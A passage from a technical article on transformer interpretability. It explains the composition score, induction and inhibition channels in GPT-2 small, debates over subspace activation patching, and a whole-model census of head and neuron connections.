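Only position 3 matches, so with large enough weights it receives nearly all the attention. The head computes its values from coordinates 1 to 3, so it reads (0, 0, 1), the code for C, and writes a vector that raises the logit for C. The stream vector at position 3 supplies both the previous token to the keys and the current token to the values. Without the previous-token head, all the keys would be zero and the induction head would spread its attention evenly.

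Elhage and colleagues found the same mechanism in their two-layer model, although real models have no such tidy coordinates. The induction heads kept working on random tokens repeated three times, where the ordinary statistics of language don't help. The mechanism also requires that W_QK W_OV give high scores to matching tokens, and that the induction head's own W_OV raise the logit of the token it attends to. Elhage and colleagues checked the matrices' eigenvalues and found that the induction heads had both properties to an extreme degree. This is further evidence for the mechanism, because a strong connection between two heads would not produce this pattern by itself.

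The connections are often more complex than one previous-token head feeding one induction head. Elhage and colleagues first reported that a single first-layer head supplied the induction heads, but later found a bug in the code behind their diagram. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer model without MLP blocks to label images of handwritten characters from examples in its input. Three first-layer heads acted as previous-token heads, and each alone was enough to give at least one of the strongest induction heads above-chance accuracy. The induction heads also read some of what the first layer wrote to the residual stream through their values. Deleting the strongest of the eight second-layer heads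 lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and deleting any one of the others hardly changed it. The remaining heads made up for the loss, so a deletion experiment can miss a connection that the model uses.

### The composition score

Because virtual weights depend only on the trained matrices, researchers can look for connections like this one without running the model. Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score for this purpose. For a writer with write matrix W and a reader with read matrix R, it is

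C = |RW| / (|R| |W|),

where |·| is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator measures the size of the virtual weights. Dividing by the two separate norms removes the effect of simply having large weights.

For two heads, W is the earlier head's W_OV. R is the later head's W_QK for keys, the transpose of W_QK for queries, and W_OV for values. Wang explains that the score for keys uses W_QK and not just W_K because a head might read some direction into its keys that no query ever matches. That direction cannot affect attention, and W_QK leaves it out.

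The score also has a geometric meaning. The singular value decomposition describes any matrix by a set of orthogonal input directions, a matching set of orthogonal output directions, and a gain for each pair. The matrix takes the component of its input along each input direction, scales it by the corresponding gain, and outputs it along the matching output direction. Let σ_k be the reader's gains, s_l the writer's gains, and θ_kl the angle between the reader's input direction k and the writer's output direction l.

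A signal that leaves the writer along direction l and enters the reader along direction k has a total gain of σ_k · cos θ_kl · s_l. The squared norm |RW|² is the sum of the squares of these gains. The decomposition's remaining directions, those on the far side of each component, do not affect the norm. Since |R|² is the sum of all σ_k² and |W|² the sum of all s_l², dividing gives Wang's identity

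C² = the sum over k and l of p_k q_l cos² θ_kl,

where p_k = σ_k² / |R|² and q_l = s_l² / |W|². The p's add up to 1, and so do the q's, so C² is a weighted average of squared cosines. It is high when the directions that the writer uses most are close to the directions that the reader amplifies most.

A neuron has only one read direction and one write direction, so for two neurons the average has a single term and C = |cos θ|. In the four-dimensional example, the three readers therefore have C values of 1, 0 and 0.71 with the writing neuron.

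The score C between two heads can reach 1 only if each head uses a single direction. Suppose both use 64 directions with equal gains, and the later head reads exactly the subspace that the earlier head writes to. Each direction matches one of the other head's directions and is orthogonal to the remaining 63, so C² = 64 · (1/64)² = 1/64 and C = 0.125. A score of 0.1 between two heads can therefore indicate a close match, although the same score between two neurons would mean they are nearly orthogonal.

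### The score expected by chance

Unrelated components rarely score zero, because two random directions are seldom exactly orthogonal. Rotating the writer's output directions at random, while keeping the gains of both components, gives the chance level.

Consider one read direction and one randomly rotated write direction, both of length 1. The squared cosines between the write direction and any d perpendicular axes add up to 1, by Pythagoras' theorem. Choose the axes so that the read direction is one of them. A random direction favours no axis, so each squared cosine has the same average, 1/d. This holds for every pair of directions in the formula for C², and a weighted average of quantities that each average 1/d also averages 1/d. Hence

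E[C²] = 1/d,

whatever the gains. In GPT-2 small, d = 768, so the average of C² is 0.0013 and the typical value of C is √0.0013 ≈ 0.036.

Scores vary around this level much more for neurons than for heads. For two neurons, C is the absolute value of a single cosine, and about 27 per cent of pairs would score above 0.04 by chance. For two heads with 64 equal gains each, C² is an average of thousands of squared cosines, so it hardly varies. By Wang's formula for the variance, a score of 0.04 would be about 11 standard deviations above the mean. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what kinds of components were compared.

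### Separate and overlapping subspaces

In the six-dimensional example, the previous-token head writes to coordinates 4 to 6 with equal gains, and the induction head's keys read the same three coordinates. This gives C² = 3 · (1/3)² = 1/3, so the score C is 0.58, compared with a chance level of √(1/6) = 0.41. The induction head's queries and values read coordinates 1 to 3, so their scores with the previous-token head are 0.

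A later head could read all its queries, keys and values from coordinates 1 to 3, for instance to look for earlier copies of the current token. All three of its scores with the previous-token head would be 0. Both heads would use the same stream at the same positions, but deleting the previous-token head would not change what the later head reads, except through normalisation.

Another later head takes its values from coordinates 3, 4 and 5, so it partly overlaps with the previous-token head. At position 3 in the table above, it reads (1, 0, 1), which combines the current token C with the previous token B. At position 4, where the previous token is C, it reads (0, 0, 0) and misses the message. Two of the three directions match, so C² = 2 · (1/3)² = 2/9 and C = 0.47.

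Changing the gains can change this score even if the overlap stays the same. If the previous-token head wrote coordinate 6 three times as strongly as the other two, most of its output would lie in the direction this reader does not read, and C would fall to 0.25. If it wrote coordinates 4 and 5 three times as strongly as coordinate 6, C would rise to 0.56.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, consider this sensitivity a weakness because a few high-gain directions can dominate the score. Their alternative, the projection kernel, sums the squared cosines between the two subspaces' directions without weighting them by gain. In the example it equals 2, the number of shared dimensions. But a direction with a tiny gain then counts as much as one that carries most of a head's output.

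### Limits of the composition score

The composition score measures what the weights allow, but a model might not use a connection on a given input. If the writing neuron has an activation of 0, it sends nothing, however large its virtual weights are. A previous-token head and an induction head may have a high score, but the induction head will find no match in a text without repetition. Wang describes the scores as a measure of potential connectivity and notes that finding which connections carry information requires recording activations.

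The score also measures only the direct route between two components. In the example at the start of this section, a neuron between the writer and the tuned reader reduced the reader's value from 6 to 3, but their score was 1 with or without that neuron. A component in between can also read a message from one direction and write it to another, so two components with a score of 0 may still affect each other.

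Normalisation adds a smaller complication. Wang includes the learned gains and mean subtraction in the read matrices, which leaves only the division by the scale factor s. This division does not change which writer connects most strongly to a reader, but it makes the strength of a route through several components uncertain.

The most serious practical problem has been noise. Merullo and colleagues found that pairs of heads known to interact in GPT-2 small did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Splitting each head into parts that each have one read direction and one write direction made the query and value examples stand out clearly, but not the key example (head 4.11 to head 5.5).

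Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the composition score can be low for a real connection, even in a two-layer model. Two previous-token heads fed the model's strongest induction head, but only one of the two pairs had a high composition score, while both scored high on the projection kernel. In GPT-2 small, the two measures agreed well across all pairs of heads, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. But among pairs in the top 3 per cent on either measure, the strong connections that researchers usually look for, the correlations fell to between −0.25 and 0.19.

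The raw score can still identify real connections in GPT-2 small. Wang used the same formula and found that head 4.11 had the strongest key connection to each of the model's induction heads. Differences in how the weights were prepared may explain part of the conflict with Merullo and colleagues' results, since Yamagiwa and colleagues report that standard preprocessing changes the scores substantially. A high score is therefore a reason to test a connection by changing the writing component's output and measuring the effect on the reading component.

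## What do individual channels in trained models look like?

The best-studied channel in a language model runs from four inhibition heads in GPT-2 small to mover head 9.9. The model uses it for indirect object identification, a task in which a text mentions Mary and John and the model must complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The channel makes the mover head attend less to the repeated name, "John", so that the model outputs "Mary". Earlier experiments had established these heads' roles, so Merullo and colleagues knew which heads communicate and could look for the directions they use in the stream.

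### Splitting a head into single directions

The singular value decomposition turns a head's matrix W_OV, which has rank 64 in GPT-2 small, into a sum of 64 parts:

W_OV = s₀ u₀ v₀ᵀ + s₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + … + s₆₃ u₆₃ v₆₃ᵀ.

Part i reads along v_i and writes along u_i with gain s_i, like a neuron without the ReLU. Merullo and colleagues number the parts from the largest gain down, starting at zero, so 8.6.2 is the part of head 8.6 with the third-largest gain.

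The composition score of whole heads had not reliably picked out the pairs known to interact. Wang's formula for the score suggests why. If q_i is part i's share of the writing head's squared gains, and C_i is the score between that part alone and the reader, then

C² = q₀ C₀² + q₁ C₁² + … + q₆₃ C₆₃².

A head's squared score is an average of its parts' squared scores, so one strong part may raise it only slightly. Suppose all 64 gains are equal, one part scores 0.3 and the rest score 0.036, the chance level in GPT-2 small. The head then scores only 0.052, which is easy to miss among heads whose scores differ for other reasons.

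In GPT-2 small, part 8.6.2 of inhibition head 8.6 connects to mover head 9.9 far more strongly than any of the other 63 parts of head 8.6, with a score 5 standard deviations above their average. Each of the other inhibition heads also has one dominant part. The duplicate-token head 3.0 connects to the inhibition heads through two parts, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2.

### What the inhibition channel carries

To test whether the model uses these directions, Merullo and colleagues removed one part at a time by setting its gain to zero. They measured the effect with an inhibition score from −1 to 1, calculated as the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Removing the part with the highest composition score lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14 per cent, except in head 7.3, where it had little effect. These drops are modest, but each edit removed only one of 64 parts in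 one head and left the other three inhibition heads intact.

The reverse experiment better shows how much the channel carries. When each inhibition head kept only its best-connected part, the average inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3, so four directions preserved over 40 per cent of the effect. When each head kept only the part with the largest gain, the score fell to 0.04, so the direction a head writes most strongly is not necessarily the one that matters to a given downstream component.

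The next experiment showed that the signal encodes the position of the name the mover head avoids. Merullo and colleagues took 200 prompts, half with the correct name first and half with the repeated name first. They replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a multiple of the write direction of part 8.10.1. A multiple of one sign made the mover head avoid whichever name came first, and the opposite sign made it avoid the second. Randomly chosen heads and parts outside the channel had no such effect.

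The replacement vector contained no information that the head had read from the prompt, so it could not have identified "John" as the name for the mover head to avoid. The channel carries a name's position, first or second in the prompt, and the mover head determines which token is there.

The duplicate-token channel has two dimensions. In long sequences of random tokens, they separate repeated tokens from the others quite well. Adding a vector from this plane to the stream at one of the two names, just before the inhibition heads, changed which name the mover head avoided.

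The inhibition heads have a similar function in ordinary text. On web pages, they are most active where the model should avoid repetition, such as in lists and after the commas in a series. Pythia-160M, a model of similar size from another family, also has an inhibition head that influences a mover head mainly through one part.

### Connections that fit the pattern less well

No single part stood out in the key connection from previous-token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5. Merullo and colleagues don't explain why, but it may be because of what the head has to transmit. A previous-token head has to transmit which of tens of thousands of tokens came before, which may take many directions at once, whereas an inhibition head needs to signal only a position, for which one direction is enough.

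Induction can still depend heavily on very few directions. Wang pooled the composition scores of all heads to find a two-dimensional subspace, and deleting it reduced induction ability by 82 to 96 per cent in six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Two dimensions are unlikely to hold the identity of every token, so this subspace probably carries something else that induction requires.

A strong connection in the weights can also have little to do with the task at hand. Part 8.3.0 has the highest score of all with mover head 9.9, but removing it lowered the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 seems to attend to words that fit the current context. After a verb such as "eating", it gave about 35 per cent of its attention to a suitable noun earlier in the text and about 5 per cent to an unsuitable one. When Merullo and colleagues added a large multiple of the part's write direction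 to the stream, the mover head's average attention to the token that head 8.3 had selected rose from 9 to 12 per cent, but the effect varied between examples. They consider the channel's function unsettled.

### The Laundry List task

A channel that carries positions should become less reliable as the number of positions grows. Merullo and colleagues designed the Laundry List task to test this. Each prompt names N objects to buy, then repeats all but one of them in a different order, and the model must supply the missing one. For example, the answer to "Today, I need to buy a pencil, a cup and a leash. First I will buy the leash, then the pencil, and finally the" is "cup". Because the order changes, an induction head cannot solve the task by continuing an earlier sequence. The task has 250 prompts for each N from 3 to 20.

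GPT-2 small answered correctly 64 per cent of the time when the list had three objects, and its accuracy fell quickly as the lists grew. It was strongly biased toward the last object on the list, whether or not that was correct. The inhibition heads attended to the repeated objects, as they do to the repeated name in the two-name task.

Scaling a single part could now move the mover head's attention only to the first or last object, so Merullo and colleagues varied three parts together (7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.10.1). They tried 21 values for each, or 9,261 combinations, and recorded which object the mover head attended to most.

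The resulting three-dimensional space is divided into regions, one for each place in the list. With three objects, the regions are large and tidy. Each additional object adds a wedge between the first and last, and the middle wedges get narrower. At around nine or ten objects, they begin to break up, so that neighbouring points select different objects.

Merullo and colleagues also set the three parts to values in the region for the correct object. This raised accuracy with three objects from 64 to 86 per cent. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51 per cent, roughly what the unmodified model achieved with four. The gain shrank as the lists got longer.

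This intervention gives the model part of the answer, because the experimenters choose the region from the position of the correct object. It therefore shows that the mover head can use a well-placed signal, and that the model often fails to produce one. The narrowing wedges plausibly explain the failures on long lists, but nobody has widened the space and checked whether accuracy recovers. Larger models also get worse on longer lists, though more slowly. Pythia-6.9B did well up to about ten objects, but Merullo and colleagues did not test whether it uses the same kind of channel.

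### Tracing the signals behind one attention decision

Merullo and colleagues started from heads whose roles were already known. Later work starts from a single attention decision and searches for whatever caused it. The method decomposes the reader's matrix W_QK instead of the writer's W_OV. If W_QK has gains σ_k, query directions u_k and key directions v_k, the attention score between positions i and j is

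the sum over k of (u_k · x_i) σ_k (v_k · x_j).

Each stream vector is also a sum of writes, so the score splits further into one term for every combination of writer and direction. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) used terms like these to estimate how much one head's write changes another head's attention score.

In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) studied cases where a head attends from one token to another. They looked for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to that token if those components had not written to that subspace. This is hard to solve because softmax makes a token's attention weight depend on the scores of all the other tokens. They therefore replaced the weight with a linear measure, the token's score minus the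 average score of the others. The subspaces they found were consistently small. Some of the signals written to them directed attention to a "sink", a token that heads attend to by default.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, returned to using the true attention weight. Their method ranks all combinations of writer and direction by their effect on this weight, then removes them one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. Most of the selected signals occupy a single direction in each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. On the two-name task, the method also keeps far fewer connections than its predecessor.

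| Model | Connections per prompt, 2025 method | Connections per prompt, 2026 method | Signals with a usable description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

For the last column, a language model generates a short description of each signal. The signal counts as interpretable if a judge model accepts the description more often for texts that activate the signal strongly than for random texts. This is a weak test, and Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive. The share of signals that pass is smallest in Gemma, the largest of the three models.

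In their traces, the signals that mover head 9.9 receives depend on whether the correct name comes first or second. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct name, "Kelly", comes second. Four heads write a feature to "Kelly" whose automatic description is "second item in a parallel pair", and inhibition head 8.6 writes the same feature at the final "to". The mover head attends to "Kelly" because the features at the two positions match. When the correct name comes first, the mover head receives signals about repeated structure in general.

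Franco and colleagues interpret these as two different mechanisms that share a head. They also report that the signals reaching the mover head in the two cases have negative cosine similarity. That would fit the line Merullo and colleagues found, where opposite signs represent opposite positions, so the two mechanisms may have more in common than their descriptions suggest.

In a similar comparison across English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, the multilingual model mGPT used the same heads for each language, but some of the signals between them were language-specific. Knowing which heads take part in a task is therefore not enough to determine which signals pass between them.

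The method explains why heads attend where they do, but not what causes an MLP block to write a signal. Most newer models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so no single W_QK describes a head. This was an obstacle for Merullo and colleagues, but Franco and colleagues solve it by first applying an equivalent rotation to the stream vectors.

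### Task subspaces in larger models

Gemma-2 2B is still a small model. Work on larger ones has mostly identified a subspace that matters without naming the components that write to it and read from it. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, studied how Llama-3-8B infers a task from examples in its prompt, such as pairs of items that share a relation. They began with a simplified model in which the correct answer is a linear function w · x of the input. If the possible tasks differ only in r directions, then w = Uβ, where U is a d-by-r matrix and β is a list of r numbers, and

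w · x = β · (Uᵀx).

A system then needs to estimate r numbers instead of d to learn the task. As Tang and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't show how a transformer learns it, but it is a reason to look for the task in a small subspace of the stream.

They ran the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one whose examples no longer shared a relation. Then they repeated the corrupted run, replacing the stream's values in the candidate subspace with those from the clean run. A subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions, less than 2 per cent of the stream's 4,096, restored 78.8 per cent of the accuracy lost to the corruption. Copying all the remaining dimensions instead restored none of it. Random subspaces of the same size, and subspaces taken from other tasks, had little effect. When the copied values came from a prompt about a different relation, the model's answers shifted towards that relation.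 Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern.

*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this kind of test to Llama-3.1 70B on four tasks, including antonyms and the capitals of countries. It corrupts the description, the labels or the query, then copies values layer by layer.

A channel connects a particular writer to a particular reader, so a subspace of this kind is only part of one. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) also looks for the readers. After finding the subspaces that matter when a model keeps track of what characters in a story believe, it projects the query matrix of every head onto them and measures the size of the result. The heads that read most strongly from the subspace that encodes the answer's location are in the later layers. The same test on value matrices also identifies later heads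 as the readers of the answer itself.

### Can patching a subspace mislead?

Copying an activation from one run into another is called activation patching. For a single direction v of length 1, patching from run A into run B gives

patched activation = b + (v · a − v · b) v,

where a and b are the original activations. If the model then behaves as it did in run A, it is tempting to conclude that it stores the relevant information along v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that this conclusion can be wrong.

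Their example is a tiny network with three hidden units. On input x, the units take the values h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is always zero, so the output comes entirely from h₃. We can patch along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1.

| Run | (h₁, h₂, h₃) | Output |
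|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Input 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Input 1, patched everywhere except along (1, 1, 0) | (3, −2, 5) | 1 |

The patch works perfectly, although h₃ stays at 1. The patched direction combines h₁, which differs between the runs but has no effect on the output, with h₂, which can affect the output but is dormant in every ordinary run. Patching uses the difference in h₁ to switch on h₂.

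MLP blocks have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, each block turns 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect downstream. Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find a direction in one such block that controls name position in the two-name task, even though earlier work had concluded that the block contributes almost nothing to the task. They expect similar directions in most MLP blocks that lie between two communicating components. They consider patching the residual stream less risky, and they found a direction there that encodes name position and held up under further experiments.

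Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that a network's activations will usually have some component along directions that later weights ignore, so even a faithful direction usually has a disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues test a direction by removing this part and checking whether the patch still works. Wu and colleagues apply the test to (0, 0, 1) in the tiny network, the direction of h₃, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the test would reject a correct direction.

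This calculation leaves the remaining direction at its reduced length. A footnote in the reply mentions that Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. Wu and colleagues expect the rescaling to make matters worse, but it moves the output all the way to 5, so the correct direction passes the test. However, (1, 1, 0) also passes, because the two directions are the same once the disconnected part is removed. The example is too small to show whether the test works.

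Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the experimental evidence. When Makelov and colleagues patched the MLP directions, the model switched to the name the patch was expected to produce on at most 4.2 per cent of prompts. Wu and colleagues consider that a failure to find anything, because they often see around 85 per cent in their own work. Makelov and colleagues relied instead on how much the patch reduces the gap between the two names' logits, but that gap can shrink a lot without changing the model's answer.

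The reply weakens the case that such directions are common in practice, but the tiny network still shows that a successful patch does not prove that a model normally uses the patched direction. Researchers looking for channels therefore need evidence besides successful patches.

One safeguard against misleading directions is to take directions from the weights instead of searching for the largest effect. A misleading direction has to combine a component the writer never changes with one the reader ignores. When a part of a head writes, it moves the stream along its whole write direction, so no component of that direction is dormant. A reader likewise responds to every direction of its own decomposition that has a non-zero gain. Merullo and colleagues also patched their inhibition channel directly, which removed 97.5 per cent of the gap between the two names and changed the answer on 35 per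 cent of prompts. A direction that Makelov and colleagues had optimised for this purpose removed 111.5 per cent of the gap and changed 45.1 per cent of answers, so the channel taken from the weights alone came close to the optimised direction.

Control patches also help, but some are weaker evidence than they look. Tang and colleagues found that patching everything outside their subspace restored no accuracy, but a wrong direction can pass the same check. In the last row of the table above, patching everything outside (1, 1, 0) has no effect, even though (1, 1, 0) is the wrong direction. Their tests with random subspaces of equal size rule out the possibility that any patch this large would have worked. Their best protection against being misled by a dormant pathway is that they patched the residual stream and did not choose the subspace by searching for an effect on the output.

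## Which components are connected across a whole model?

The channels described so far were found in studies that started with a known task or a single attention decision. Wang instead computed the composition score for every possible writer-reader pair in a model before looking for known circuits in the results. The study covers GPT-2 small, medium and large, GPT-Neo-125M, and three Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

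The components that write to the residual stream are the attention heads, the neurons, and the token and position embedding tables. The components that read from it are the heads (through queries, keys or values), the neurons and the unembedding matrix. A writer and a reader can form a pair if the writer comes earlier in the network. GPT-2 small has 633 million possible pairs and Pythia-6.9B has 134 billion. In both models, more than 98 per cent of these are pairs of neurons.

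### Two baselines

Wang compares the scores with two baselines. The random baseline is the chance level under random rotation, an average C² of 1/d. A pair's distance from it is

z = (C² − 1/d) / (standard deviation of C² under random rotation).

In GPT-2 small, for example, C² for writing head 4.7 and reading head 8.10 is 15.7 standard deviations above chance (z = 15.7), but their score C is only 20 per cent above chance, at 0.043 instead of 0.036. If the two heads were perfectly orthogonal, C² would be 0 and z would be −36, so one standard deviation is 1/36 of the average C². The pair's C² is therefore 1 + 15.7/36 = 1.44 times the chance level, and taking the square root makes C 1.2 times the chance level.

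The trained-pair baseline compares each pair with others of the same kind that are the same number of layers apart in the same trained model. It uses the median score and a measure of spread that a few very strong pairs cannot distort. Wang then selects the pairs that stand out, using a threshold meant to keep false selections below 5 per cent.

The number of connections found depends heavily on the baseline. GPT-2 small's pairs of heads have 28,512 possible connections, counting queries, keys and values separately. About 47 per cent of these lie at least two standard deviations above the random baseline, but only 1,051, or 3.7 per cent, stand out from other trained pairs. Using trained pairs as the baseline relies on the assumption that real connections are rare. If most pairs of heads do communicate a little, this method will miss the ordinary connections.

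### Head pairs above and below chance

Between 70 and 89 per cent of head pairs, depending on the model, lie more than two standard deviations from the random baseline. In an untrained model, only 2 to 3 per cent lie that far from it on either side. The table gives the percentages above and below chance for four of the seven models.

| Model | Queries, above / below | Keys, above / below | Values, above / below |
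|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 61 / 27 | 55 / 34 | 25 / 65 |
| GPT-2 large | 70 / 15 | 63 / 23 | 32 / 51 |
| Pythia-160M | 65 / 16 | 50 / 27 | 21 / 63 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50 / 10 | 84 / 4 | 31 / 50 |

Wang calls the pairs below chance "avoidant", because the reader's subspace is closer to orthogonal to the writer's than a random one would be. We would expect this if training kept some signals away from components that don't need them. But the separation is usually partial. The avoidant value connections in GPT-2 small have a median z of −10, which would put C² only 28 per cent below chance, using the standard deviation from the example above.

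Most value connections are avoidant in every model except Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B, where 50 per cent are. This fits Elhage and colleagues' finding that heads in their small models made little use of V-composition, but Wang has no explanation for the avoidance.

Avoidance develops later in training than alignment. After 1,000 of Pythia-160M's 143,000 training steps, 73 per cent of query connections and 61 per cent of key connections were above chance, and almost none were below. The avoidant share of value connections was 7 per cent at that point, 45 per cent after 4,000 steps and 63 per cent at the end. In Pythia-2.8B, that share rose from 0 to 9 to 50 per cent. Perhaps components first converge on a few useful directions and later move apart, but the census can't show why the scores change.

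### How far apart are connected heads?

In GPT-2 small, the median distance from writer to reader is five layers for head pairs that stand out from other trained pairs and four layers for all possible pairs. About 6 per cent of pairs in adjacent layers have at least one selected connection, compared with 14 per cent of pairs ten layers apart.

The trained-pair baseline compares each pair of heads only with others at the same distance, so these figures don't show that distant heads have stronger connections than neighbouring ones. Against the random baseline, the above-chance pairs in GPT-2 small are concentrated among writers in layers 2 to 6 and readers one to three layers later. The heads in layer 0 are the clearest case of long-range connection. They align strongly with the heads of layers 10 and 11 and with the unembedding, while their scores with the heads of layers 1 to 7 are mostly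 below chance.

How far apart connected heads appear to be also depends on the measure. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the composition score often gives high ranks to pairs of heads in distant layers, such as layers 1 and 11. Their projection kernel, which ignores gains, makes the flow from layer to layer easier to see, so some of the long-range pattern may come from a few high-gain directions.

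### Connections between neurons

For two neurons, the score is the absolute cosine. Wang found 140,927 pairs with a cosine of at least 0.2 among 623 million in GPT-2 small, while chance would produce about 14. Of these, 2,066 have a cosine of at least 0.5, where chance would produce essentially none. Wang calls these pairs wires. Pythia-6.9B has 1,837 wires.

About one in 300,000 neuron pairs in GPT-2 small is a wire, and most pairs have scores near chance. On ordinary text, the activations of wired neurons have a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. A working connection would produce such a correlation, but two neurons that read similar inputs could also correlate without one affecting the other.

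Wang also tested connections from neurons to induction heads. In GPT-2 small, removing the 1,000 neurons with the highest combined scores for connections to the five strongest induction heads reduced the model's induction ability by 19.5 per cent. Removing random sets with the same number of neurons per layer reduced it by 0.1 per cent. Removing only the top 100 neurons reduced it by less than 1 per cent, so the contribution is spread over hundreds of neurons.

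### Removing a community of heads

Wang built a graph linking any two heads that had at least one selected connection, then ran an algorithm that groups densely linked heads. It divided GPT-2 small's heads into five communities, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's strongest induction heads. In each of ten runs with different random starts, one community also contained all five. Such an algorithm will divide almost any graph into groups, so Wang tested whether removing the 30-head community affected induction.

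The test text is a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Only the second block is predictable, because the model can copy it from the first. Wang defines the induction gain as the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, measured in nats. In GPT-2 small, the average loss falls from 12.6 to 0.2 nats, a gain of 12.4.

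Wang removed a head by replacing the value information it carries with the average of that information over many texts. The head still writes to the stream, but it always writes the same vector.

| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Number | Induction gain lost | Rise in text loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.09 |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.03 |
| Other community heads | 24 | 13.5% | 0.21 |
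| Community without induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 0.31 |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 0.51 |

Removing each of five random sets of 30 heads, matched to the community layer by layer, reduced the gain by a median of 1.9 per cent and at most 4.9 per cent. The table also shows that heads can replace one another. Removing head 4.11 or the 24 others separately has a fairly small effect, but removing them together removes 72.9 per cent of the gain. The map therefore groups heads whose role researchers could easily miss if they deleted them one at a time.

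The community does more than copy random tokens. Removing it raises the loss on ordinary text from the Pile, a large public text collection, by 0.51 nats, which means the probability the model gives the correct next token falls by a factor of 1.7 on average (geometric mean). Some of this increase is expected, because ordinary text also contains repetition. Wang does not report the text loss for the random sets of heads, so it is unclear how much damage removing any 30 heads would do.

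The result replicates cleanly in GPT-2 medium, where removing 47 heads reduces the gain by 93.4 per cent and removing random sets reduces it by 2.0 per cent. In the larger models, the communities are too big for as clear a comparison. Pythia-2.8B's community has 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, so the layer-matched control sets had to include 222 heads from the community, and removing these control sets reduced the gain by 90.5 per cent. Removing random heads from outside the community reduced it by 2.9 per cent, but those heads were not matched by layer.

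### Deleting two dimensions of the stream

Wang also used the map to look for directions in the stream that many components share. The total for each direction is the sum of its squared scores with every head's query, key, value and output matrices and with the embedding and unembedding matrices. Wang took the ten orthogonal directions with the highest totals and kept the two that carry the most positional information relative to token information. In GPT-2, the positional part comes from the position embeddings. Pythia has no position embedding table, so Wang estimated the positional part from activations on random tokens, and the choice of directions therefore depends on activations as well as weights.

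These are the two dimensions mentioned earlier, whose deletion removed 82 to 96 per cent of induction ability in six models. Wang deleted them before every layer and before the unembedding. The table compares this with deleting the two directions along which the stream varies most on ordinary text, found by principal component analysis (PCA), and with deleting two random directions. Each cell shows the induction gain lost and the rise in text loss in nats.

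| Model | Wang's directions | PCA directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% / 1.6 | 87.4% / 7.0 | 0.2% / 0.1 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% / 3.4 | 88.5% / 7.7 | 1.3% / 0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% / 1.3 | 86.6% / 3.4 | 0.1% / 0.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8% / 8.1 | 42.0% / 3.8 | 3.0% / 0.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% / 9.7 | 78.0% / 7.2 | 0.2% / 0.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% / 8.6 | 84.5% / 8.2 | 0.2% / 0.0 |

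Induction clearly depends on these directions, but so does much else. Even the smallest rise in text loss, 1.3 nats, cuts the probability of the correct token by a factor of 3.7 on average. In the Pythia models the rise is 8.1 to 9.7 nats. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give a total loss of only 10.8 nats, so these models have lost nearly all their ability to predict text, not just induction.

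The evidence for selectivity is stronger in GPT-2. Deleting Wang's directions reduces induction about as much as deleting the PCA directions, but harms predictions on ordinary text much less. It also raises the loss on the first random block by at most 1.1 nats, so the gain falls mostly because copying fails. The random directions are a weak control, because a random direction usually carries little of the stream's content. Deleting any heavily used direction might do serious damage, and the PCA results suggest that it often does.

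### Overlap between components that cannot communicate

Many pairs of components can score far from chance without communicating. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the subspaces of heads in GPT-2 small with random subspaces of the same size. On the projection kernel, two random 64-dimensional subspaces in a stream of width 768 score 64²/768 = 5.3 on average. Scores between the query subspaces of two heads departed furthest from this baseline. Heads only read through their queries, so this overlap must have a cause other than one head sending information to another, such as several heads reading the same useful directions.

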